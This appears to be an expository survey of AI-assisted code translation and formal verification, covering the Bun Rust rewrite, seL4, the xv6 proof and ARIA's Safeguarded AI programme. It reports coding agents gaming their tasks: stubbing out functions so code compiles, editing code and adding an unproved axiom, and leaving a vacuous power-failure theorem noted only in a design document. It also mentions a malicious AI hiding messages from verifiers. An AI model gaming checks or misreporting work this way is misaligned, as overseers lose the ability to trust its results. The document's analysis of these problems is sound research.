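Code that passes its tests can still be poor. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compares automatic and human translations of GNU coreutils, the basic commands of most Linux systems. The newer automatic tools removed some unsafe code, but they often introduced possible panics and threading problems and made the code slower.

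### Bun moves to Rust in 11 days

The fastest large translation so far was of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, had grown tired of memory leaks and use-after-free crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

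Sumner first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then studied how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for errors. The reviewers saw only the proposed changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once.

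When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with stubs, much as in the libgit2 experiment. Sumner changed the instructions, and the agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. The main check on behaviour was Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so works whatever language Bun is written in. The suite makes about 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. Sumner merged the new version when all tests passed on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

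The tests missed at least 19 errors, all of which Bun's developers have since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. In one case, a check also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the check, but Rust removed it from the release version, so the file was never added and a feature for web developers stopped working.

By July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks, roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Most of these blocks were a single line, often a call to a C or C++ library. Android has a similar percentage, but Bun's unsafe code came from a rapid mechanical translation, so Android's low rate of vulnerabilities may not carry over to Bun. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* summarizes a bug report from the time of the rewrite. The bug let safe code obtain a reference to memory the program had already released, and an unsafe block hid the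 problem from the compiler.

Still, the new version is better in ways that users can measure. After building the same project 2,000 times, the old Bun used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, found that a memory leak and a recurring deadlock had disappeared. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Bun released it as the stable version 1.4 in August. The Bun translation shows that AI can translate a large program quickly when the program has thorough tests and a maintainer who wants the change, but many old C libraries have neither.

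### Who would look after the translations

IFP, an American think tank, proposed in August 2025 to translate such libraries on a large scale. Under its plan, the Great Refactor, a new nonprofit would secure 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030 for about $100 million. Its staff would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and enough tests, check the translations, and help maintainers and Linux distributions adopt them.

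| Project | Cost per original line | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand, estimate cited by Wallach | $1,000 | The whole rewrite |
| Great Refactor, proposed | $1 | Translation, checking and help with adoption |
| Bun | $0.31 | Model use, without Sumner's time |
| libgit2 program | $0.02 | Model use for the first version, which crashed |

The costs suggest that the Great Refactor's budget would cover the translation several times over, leaving most of the money for checking and adoption, which are harder. IFP expects savings of about $2 billion, assuming among other things that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million on average. Given its other assumptions, the savings would reach $2 billion only if the 100 million lines contain about 100,000 vulnerabilities. That number is plausible for neglected C code but probably too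 high for libraries that fuzzers have tested for years.

A faithful translation also preserves old bugs. One reason to keep them is that other programs may rely on them. Bun's translation carried over an error in which the program used a list position just past the end. On Mac and Linux, the old version would have written outside the list, but the Rust version panicked instead, which is much less dangerous. Rust gives no such protection against logic bugs.

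IFP recognizes that maintainers may not know Rust. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for 20 years cannot easily judge thousands of lines in another language, and may not want to. Bun's developers could compare the old and new code side by side because Sumner had insisted on a close translation. A close translation is easier for current maintainers to follow, but it leaves more unsafe code and less idiomatic Rust.

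If the maintainers decline, the translation becomes a second version that somebody else has to keep up to date. This has happened with curl, a tool and library that many programs use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, discusses AI-written Rust versions in a November 2026 post that Willison quotes in *120 posts tagged “rust”*. While agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, the curl project fixed about 200 bugs in the original, including a few vulnerabilities, and the translations had none of these fixes. Agents could copy them across, but someone would have to keep paying for that and checking the results, while most users stayed with the original.

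Microsoft's compiler Eurydice generates C from verified Rust, which lets Microsoft serve C users without maintaining two versions by hand. Microsoft plans to keep the generated C in SymCrypt next to the Rust source, so developers would change only the Rust. This works because SymCrypt's own engineers have chosen to write in Rust. An outside group translating somebody else's library cannot make that choice for its developers.

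### Translating a program or proving it safe as it is

Proofs about existing machine code, like those for the 123 open-source libraries, avoid most of these difficulties. The program and its language stay the same for maintainers and users, so nobody has to show that a new version behaves like the old one. The no-crash theorems also rule out every kind of crash, whereas a Rust program can still panic. Proving such a theorem would have required someone to fix the error in Bun's list if an entry point could reach it.

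Translation has a different advantage that grows over time. Rust's compiler checks the whole program at every build, within seconds or minutes and at almost no cost, so it will also check features added later. A machine-code proof, by contrast, may need repair after each change. Proving the existing code therefore looks like the better choice for a stable library whose maintainers prefer C, while translation probably gives more protection for the money if the program changes every week and its developers are willing to switch.

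Some programs, such as firmware (the software built into devices), suit neither approach well. Firmware often contains processor instructions and direct hardware access that safe Rust cannot express, as Arvinte and Cornelius acknowledge, and a proof about it needs a formal model of that hardware. For the unsafe code that remains in Rust programs, Google is developing Anneal, which lets developers specify what each unsafe function requires and prove in Lean that the function is sound. According to the Lean talk, an AI agent has already written unsafe Rust and proved its soundness this way. If such proofs become routine, a team could let the compiler check most of a translated program and use proofs only for the few per cent that it cannot check.

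## seL4 and the slow adoption of verified software

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and decides what every other program may do. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished proving that its C code does what its specification says. On July 29, 2014, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers made the code and the proofs open source. Anyone who has considered using seL4 since then has had the proof for nothing, yet it is still a specialist product. Its history therefore gives some idea of which obstacles will remain once AI makes other proofs nearly free.

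### What the proof cost and what it assumes

seL4 is a microkernel. It does only the most basic jobs, such as keeping programs' memory apart and passing messages between them, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. The version verified in 2009 had about 8,700 lines of C. Of the 20 person-years that the proof took, about 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof had 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, puts today's total at well over a million.

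The seL4 proof was not unusually expensive for critical software. If a person-year cost $200,000, the proof cost $4 million. Conventional high-assurance certification would have cost $87 million, by a common rule of thumb of $10,000 a line. Heiser (2026) argues in *seL4* that the proof took no more effort than traditionally engineered high-assurance code, which comes with no guarantee.

The central theorem is that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow, so the kernel cannot crash or write outside its buffers. Further proofs show that seL4 can stop a program from changing data (integrity) or learning it (confidentiality) without permission. For some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled code matches the C, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

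In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, finished the confidentiality proof for AArch64 (64-bit Arm). Functional correctness and integrity had already been proved there, so this completed the security proofs for seL4's code on AArch64, 17 years after the first proof for an older 32-bit Arm chip. These proofs all apply to a single processor core, and work on a multi-core version is still in progress.

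The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users have to take on trust, including about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and the correct handling of processor caches. Users also have to trust that devices that write directly to memory won't overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

Some of these assumptions have been wrong. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw on 32-bit Arm that affected every earlier version, including verified ones. A program with the right permissions could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use, which the kernel did not check for. The theorem did not rule this out because it assumed cache operations were correct. Anthropic later reported more issues, which the developers fixed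 in version 17.0.0 after auditing the code that the proofs do not cover. AI can thus make a verified system safer by searching its trusted base for bugs as well as by extending its proofs.

### From a helicopter to an electric car

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested seL4 on an autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. seL4 gives each program capabilities, tokens that let it use particular pieces of memory or message channels and nothing else. If the camera software has no capability for a channel to the flight controls, it cannot send them commands, even when an attacker controls it completely. In a 2015 test, professional hackers started with access to one of the helicopter's onboard systems but failed to take over the flight controls.

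In 2021 DARPA invited visitors at DEF CON, a hacker conference, to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that no one compromised the seL4-based system. Such attacks test things that the theorems leave out, such as the real hardware, although a few failed attempts cannot prove that a system is secure.

seL4 now runs in national security systems, in an aircraft-to-ground communication system and in electric cars from the Chinese company NIO, beginning with the ONVO L60 in 2024. NIO counts more than 600,000 vehicles with its SkyOS software, but SkyOS is a family of systems that includes one based on Android, so the number of cars with seL4 is lower. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also helped Australia's defence scientists build a device that shows classified information from several networks on one screen. Nearly all of these users have unusually strong reasons to care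 about security or safety.

### Why verified cryptography spread more easily

Verified cryptography has reached far more people. Firefox, the Python language and the Linux kernel have all adopted code from HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic algorithms. Every correct version of SHA-256, one of the library's fingerprinting algorithms, returns the same 32 bytes for the same input, so Python's developers could replace the old code with verified code without changing any Python programs. Python programmers did not have to learn about proofs or even know about the change.

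Even this kind of replacement can cause friction. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the barriers to verification, mentions that code style affected Firefox's adoption of HACL*, because generated code may not follow an organization's conventions for names, comments and layout.

The same essay contrasts OpenSSL, a very popular library for secure internet connections, with miTLS, a verified alternative that researchers developed over ten years. Few developers use miTLS. The functions that programs call in miTLS are fundamentally different from OpenSSL's, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. Moving to seL4 is an even bigger step because it changes the layer on which all other software runs. AI could make switching easier by rewriting verified code to provide the functions that existing programs call.

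### A kernel proof written by AI agents

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Its developers did not design it with verification in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they and a large number of Claude Code agents verified it in 102 days. That time includes building MachCSL, a framework for proofs about machine code that runs while other processor cores, devices and interrupts are active.

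Their main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. To prove this, the agents had to show that the kernel starts correctly, loads the right program from disk and protects it from other programs. All of this must hold in whatever order the eight cores act, and even if the power fails halfway through.

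The theorem covers the compiled machine code, including the start-up code, the assembly code and the disk's direct access to memory, which seL4's proofs assume to work correctly. It is weaker than seL4's proofs in other respects, since it does not guarantee that the system ever prints anything or that one program cannot learn another's data.

The project found ten bugs in the xv6 kernel, one in its text-search program, one in the official RISC-V processor model, and one in the tool that translates this model into Lean. One kernel bug resembled the averaging error. xv6 counts each file's names, and with enough names the count wrapped round to a negative number, so deleting one of them crashed the kernel. The researchers found another bug only when they specified the command that ends a process. If someone asked xv6 to end process 0, it marked an unused slot, and some future process would die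 as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules, so proving that the kernel never crashes would not have revealed it.

Agents wrote about 1.27 million of the proof's 1.6 million lines, or about 190 for each line of xv6, and tools generated the other 330,000. The agents ran for a total of 2,153 hours. Their subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, many as simple as "finish the consoleintr proof".

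The researchers' main contribution was the design. When agents first specified the file system, they described every operation in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile for the agents to finish the proofs. The proofs succeeded after the researchers made the agents define files and directories as objects in their own right. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without progress until the researchers discarded the work and restarted with more precise instructions. Three parts of the project took three attempts each.

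Agents also took shortcuts. One was trying to prove a function correct and had not noticed that it contained a bug, so it changed the xv6 code and added an unproved axiom to get past the difficulty. Near the end, the researchers asked whether all the projects were complete and learned that the theorem about power failures was vacuous. It assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so there was no damage to recover from. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

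Finishing in 102 days therefore depended on who was supervising. Kaashoek helped create xv6, and both researchers had verified file systems before. A company without researchers with that experience could have bought the same subscriptions and ended up with the vacuous theorem.

### Barriers in the engineering

Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the proof, but the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in that specification and 200 in a more detailed one. About half of these changes dealt with bugs in the design or its algorithms. For xv6, defining what a session may print took 1,591 lines, although the theorem covers only five commands and ways of combining them. To find errors in rough specifications with little effort, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents try to prove them, even when they expected the attempt to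 fail, but the two researchers still had to decide what the system should do.

AI has reduced the effort of proof repair much more. When seL4's developers added a simple operation to the kernel, they needed one day to write it and less than a week to adjust the proof. A more fundamental change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of new proof work. The xv6 proofs are about machine code, so every change to the source broke many of them. Agents repaired the proofs after 26 such updates. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the new code contained an extra check and a specification had to change with it.

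Most of those updates were small. seL4's users have waited years for larger additions to be verified. Car makers, for example, need a version that lets vital and less vital tasks share a processor without delaying each other. The code for this version existed long before the proof, so anyone who needed the feature had to use an unverified kernel. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for RISC-V in 2026 and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm.

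A separate problem is that seL4 has no file system, networking or drivers of its own, and a proof about the kernel does not supply them. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes". His group is developing LionsOS, an open-source system that runs on seL4, to provide them. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, though this is slower.

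Coding agents should make drivers much less work to write. But many devices write directly to memory, and seL4's guarantees hold only if their drivers are verified or confined by special hardware. The xv6 project shows that agents can prove a disk driver correct, but also how easily the model of a device can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator and two processor designs and found 35 differences from their model. In the most serious one, their model handled disk requests in order, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. They had to change the model and redo the proofs that depended on it.

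Verified software also has a reputation for being slow. This is partly true of CompCert, a verified C compiler, whose output can run more slowly because nobody has verified some of the aggressive optimizations that other compilers use. AI should help verify more of them, because proving that an optimization preserves a program's meaning is a well-specified task. Slowness does not explain seL4's limited use, since Heiser describes seL4 as the benchmark for microkernel performance.

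### Expertise, rules and incentives

Designing a good system on top of seL4 takes expertise that few people have. Heiser writes that most successful deployments so far involved either seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of the creators' university, and that this is "clearly inhibiting seL4's uptake". But Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry. The short prompts in the xv6 project suggest this is true for writing proofs, but the repeated redesigns are evidence against it for designing systems.

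Regulation can remove the advantage of having a proof. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets mandatory security requirements for digital products and will apply in full from December 2027. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for it, and authorities will presume that a product that follows one complies with the law. June Andronick of Proofcraft found that the draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. Under that draft, the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to scan the code for memory errors with an analysis tool, or write it in a memory-safe language, even though the proof rules those errors out.

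Andronick proposed adding formal verification to the standard as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. By the seL4 summit in September 2026, the drafters had accepted all three additions, though the standard was not yet final. Andronick's submissions may have removed an obstacle that better AI would not have removed.

A panel at the same summit discussed a wider deadlock. Companies will not invest in better verification tools until there is a market for them. The market will not grow until authorities require verification, and authorities will not require a technology whose tools and workforce are immature. AI could help break this cycle by improving the tools before the market exists, but authorities would still need time to trust them.

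Buyers have trouble seeing what they would gain from a verified kernel. They can measure a kernel's speed and count its drivers, but a proof's benefit is that certain attacks fail, and to a buyer a failed attack looks the same as no attack. Public success stories would help, but many products that use seL4 are not or cannot be public, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. Dehnel-Wild blames the field for some of the buyers' doubt, citing a history of over-promising and a habit of staying in the lab instead of supporting customers.

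Software makers also have little financial reason to pay for proofs, as Kleppmann noted, and most software licences exclude liability for damage from flaws. The incentive is even weaker for open-source software, because everyone benefits from a proof and no single organization has a strong reason to pay for it. AI makes proofs cheaper but doesn't change who pays for them. The Cyber Resilience Act may strengthen incentives more, since it introduces penalties for manufacturers. Manufacturers will probably be able to comply without proofs, though, because hardly any operating system has them.

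### How much cheap proofs will change

Some researchers think the cost of writing proofs is the main obstacle to adoption. Graciolli and Amin write in *You Don't Know Jack About Formal Verification* that AI is "removing the biggest barrier to formal verification" by eliminating this cost. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* makes a similar case. It names Amazon's cloud division and MongoDB as the main technology companies that use verification in development. It argues that existing tools cover too little or need too much specialist labour to be worth the money for most businesses, and expects that AI can probably help overcome this.

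Others expect the remaining barriers to matter more. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* notes that even most developers of high-assurance software, such as medical devices and aircraft, do not use formal methods. It also says that verification requires a specification first. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that AI makes proofs abundant but that connecting them is a bottleneck. Researchers have produced dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of C and of how programs share memory, so a proof about one component often cannot be combined with a proof about another.

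seL4 supports the second group, because its proof has been free since 2014 and adoption has still been slow. HACL* supports the first, since it spread once somebody had paid for the proofs. The two cases differ in how much else users had to change. Cheap proofs will probably spread quickly through components that have an agreed specification and can replace old code unnoticed, and much more slowly through systems that users must redesign their products to adopt.

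Size may limit even the first kind. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code, starting from 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. By that rule, verifying the 6,657 lines of xv6 should have taken 20 × 0.6657², or about 9 person-years. Two people working all 102 days would have spent about 0.56 person-years, which makes AI's speed-up roughly sixteenfold. The essay's most plausible range for the next few years was 3 to 10 times. The comparison is rough, because the theorems proved about the two kernels differ and the seL4 team had to build many of its own tools.

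At the same speed-up, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000/16, or 125 person-years, and Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 20 million person-years. The estimate falls sharply if engineers can divide a program into independent parts. By the same rule, twenty modules of 5,000 lines would need 5 person-years each, or 100 in total, which the speed-up would reduce to about 6. Heiser warns that such savings are optimistic, since the modules' specifications together are usually longer than a single one for the whole program. Somebody also has to find divisions that keep each specification short, which was the task the agents did worst in the xv6 project.

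## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

The proofs about seL4 and xv6 concern what happens inside a computer. An AI system that runs a power grid or plans a hospital's drug supply could hurt people by making bad decisions, even if its code had no bugs. In May 2024, 17 researchers, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed a way to extend formal verification to such decisions. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), describes a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a checkable safety guarantee relative to a model of the world.

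Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can reveal dangers but cannot rule them out. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers hope AI safety can improve as bridge-building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

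### A guarantee that depends on a model

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A hypothetical hospital delivery robot shows how they fit together. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. According to the world model, the robot travels at 1 metre a second and can stop in half a second, and people walk at up to 2 metres a second in any direction. The robot's sensors detect everyone who comes within 1.25 metres, but have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each trip.

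The robot travels a quarter of a metre while braking steadily for half a second, and a person can cover one metre in that time. If the robot starts to brake as soon as somebody is 1.25 metres away, it will have stopped by the time they can meet. Only a sensor failure can lead to a violation of the rule, so the verifier can certify that the probability of a violation is at most one in a million per trip. In general, the guarantee has the form "the probability of harm is at most ε, if the world model holds".

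The model allows people to make any movement up to the speed limit, rather than predicting where they will walk, and the proof covers all of these movements. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. The approach makes the robot so cautious that it would hardly move in a crowded corridor.

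The robot's route planner could be a neural network that nobody understands. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, describes a design in which a verifier checks each action before the system takes it. For the robot, it would check that braking will still work after the next movement. If the check fails or takes too long, a simple backup controller brakes. The robot starts in a position where braking works, and every permitted movement leads to another such position, so the robot can always stop. The design therefore doesn't require a proof about the network's own outputs.

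### What a wrong world model does to the risk

The hospital has doors, which the world model leaves out. Somebody who steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead of the robot can collide with it, although the proof is valid. Suppose the hospital's managers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some such way, and that a trip would then cause a collision with probability 10%. The overall risk per trip is at most

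0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. This is a thousand times the certified limit, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A stronger proof that lowered the limit to one in a billion would reduce the overall risk by only 0.1%. Inspecting the building until the chance of a wrong model fell to 0.1% would reduce it by about 90%.

The same mistake also affects every trip. Over 100 trips, a wrong model would make a collision almost certain, so the overall risk would be about 1%, the chance that the model is wrong. That 1% is a judgement that no proof can supply, and a guarantee that omits it makes the system look much safer than it is.

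Dalrymple and colleagues treat a simpler case, in which the model has a small chance δ of being wrong at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1−δ)ⁿ. If δ is 0.01% per hour, that is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. They therefore suggest approving systems for a limited time and verifying them again before each renewal. They also want monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a trustworthy backup when the two diverge. Such monitoring works well when the first sign of trouble is something like a near miss in a corridor, but it is poorly suited to side effects that take years to appear.

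Proponents of guaranteed safe AI respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then dispute a particular assumption, such as how fast people walk. This is an advantage over tests whose assumptions nobody has written down, though writing assumptions down does not make them true.

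### Levels of ambition

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The same rank means different things for different parts.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
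| 2 | AI-generated causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by human experts | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Fuzzing from outside |
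| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, concentrating on likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
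| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The no-crash proofs for open-source libraries reach level 9, but their specification is at level 3 because not crashing is a limited property. Verifier level 10 adds little to a formal proof, because people can trust the proof without reading it. Nobody knows how to reach the top specification level, which would require writing down everything people want.

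### ARIA's first plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has put £59 million into a programme built on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, its first director, published the initial thesis in February 2024. He wanted to show that a "gatekeeper" could make powerful AI safe to use in critical systems. The gatekeeper would work in four steps:

1. AI models help experts to write a world model and a specification, and people review every change, as programmers review code.
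2. A training loop turns a powerful AI model into a controller for the task, using the verifier's counterexamples as extra training data.
3. Other AI models search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a verified program checks the proof.
4. People representing those affected decide whether to deploy the controller.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant as a response to a sceptical claim. "Scaffolding" would develop the languages and software for models, specifications and proofs, in response to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. "Machine learning" was a response to the claim that provably safe systems could not compete with ordinary ones, and "Applications" to the claim that nobody would use them.

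The thesis includes a sample specification, which requires the probability that the AI harms anyone to be below one in 10,000. A person counts as harmed only if they would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. This is more precise than most statements about AI safety, but it leaves much open. An AI that does nothing would meet the specification, so engineers also have to specify success at the task. Somebody must decide what counts as harm, such as whether a ten-minute power cut harms a shopkeeper. Somebody must also choose the limit. If 10,000 systems each only just met this one, about one of them would be expected to harm somebody.

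Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understood in principle and could predict, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and running mobile networks. Even for these applications, building a world model takes a lot of ordinary research. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to learn how the processes work before it could model them.

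Dalrymple's larger political aim was to convince governments and companies that they could reach safe superhuman AI in under 15 years while using powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. His simplified game-theoretic model implied that if the restricted systems also delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way, the rivals could all do better by agreeing to wait. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (August 2024) added ideas for international cooperation, including joint funding and information-sharing.

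### Why the programme changed

ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning area and planned to give it to a single non-profit with strict security. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that most of the abilities the money was meant to develop would soon "come online" by default. When he told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the process immediately.

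ARIA redirected the money to the tools, then dropped its planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan was based on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA considers falsified. The assumption mattered because a gatekeeper gives little protection if anyone can use an equally powerful model without one.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. On May 20, 2026, she published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), which gives another reason for the change: a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. It is building open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs in parallel, and interfaces that help people examine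 what the agents have assumed.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now invites teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each component. This approach resembles DARPA's HACMS programme, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive. Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027.

The cancelled award is good evidence that AI's skill at proofs and modelling exceeded the expectations of someone who had planned a programme around it. It is weaker evidence about guarantees for physical systems, because ARIA changed direction before the main demonstrations. ARIA attributed the change to urgency and the faster feedback in information technology, not to a failure of the method. The programme will now spend its remaining time mostly on systems whose environment consists of other computers, where world models are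 easiest to build and test. Ammann still lists energy grids, medical devices and scientific models as later targets.

### Which parts AI has sped up

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 17 researchers, called writing code to a specification and proving it correct the "two really hard steps" in producing software with a proof. Three years later, AI agents do both for programs of thousands of lines. AI progress has helped the verifier most, because proof checkers provide a good training reward.

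Most of that evidence comes from ordinary programs, but a controller for a physical system needs proofs about temperatures, voltages and speeds that vary continuously. One technique is to use a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller keeps vaccines near 5 °C. Each minute it halves the difference from 5 °C, and the surroundings then change the temperature by at most 1 degree. If the difference is at most 2 degrees now, it will be at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later, and by the same argument it will never exceed 2. The certificate is the range from 3 to 7 °C, and that one-line calculation is enough to check it.

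Such a band, or a more complicated equivalent, can be extremely difficult to find when a neural network controls hundreds of quantities. Ammann wants AI to do this search too, while a small trusted program checks the result. The task suits AI for the same reason that proof-writing does. But if somebody leaves the refrigerator door open and the temperature changes by 2 degrees a minute, the certificate no longer applies, and a faster search would not fix that.

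AI progress has helped less with specifications. Recent models are much better at translating textbook mathematics into Lean, and they can draft a specification, criticize it, or find a case where two versions differ. Dalrymple and colleagues predicted these uses in 2024. This help does not settle what should count as harm or how much risk is acceptable, which are questions for the people affected. Ammann has funded social scientists to study how to combine conflicting preferences. Ammann also observes that as proofs become easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

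Gaps in a specification also become more dangerous when the AI system is powerful. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once an AI system optimizes against it. For instance, a malicious AI could prove that an engineering design is safe but hide a message in its unimportant details, because the specification covers the structure's strength and not what the drawings communicate.

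World models of people, living things and societies have probably gained least from AI progress. AI can extract figures from scientific papers, turn them into a probabilistic program and suggest corrections, so a first draft of a model takes far less work. But only observation and experiment can show whether the draft is true, and they can go only as fast as the thing being studied. Even in software, where tests take seconds, the researchers who verified xv6 had to correct their model of a disk.

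Rare events make the problem worse. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. It takes three million miles to bring that chance down to 5%. The evidence can also go out of date because, as they point out, other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

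Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify that models of climate, epidemics and the economy are consistent instead of correct. This would catch contradictions between, say, a model of a lockdown and a model of electricity demand. A consistent model can still be wrong about both, so putting an upper bound on the probability of harm would require further evidence.

### The claim that proof is the only path

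Eight months before the 2024 proposal, two of its co-authors had made a stronger claim. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The argument has three steps:

1. However intelligent an AI system is, it cannot prove something false or do something that is provably impossible.
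2. People can check proofs cheaply with simple, reliable programs, so they do not have to trust the AI that wrote them.
3. If computers, laboratories and weapons refuse to act without a valid proof of safety, no AI can use them to cause harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this approach to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to create a virus. The AI that designs molecules would produce only designs proven safe for people. Computer chips would not run uncertified AI programs, DNA synthesizers would not make sequences that lack a proof, and drones would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the controlling software not to be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) describes the goal as making harm impossible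 according to the laws of physics.

The weak point is the move from "provably impossible" in step 1 to real devices in step 3. A proof shows that something cannot happen in a formal model, but an attacker acts in the real world. NASA engineers formally checked part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their result covered the logic of the design but not the Martian atmosphere or a defective transistor.

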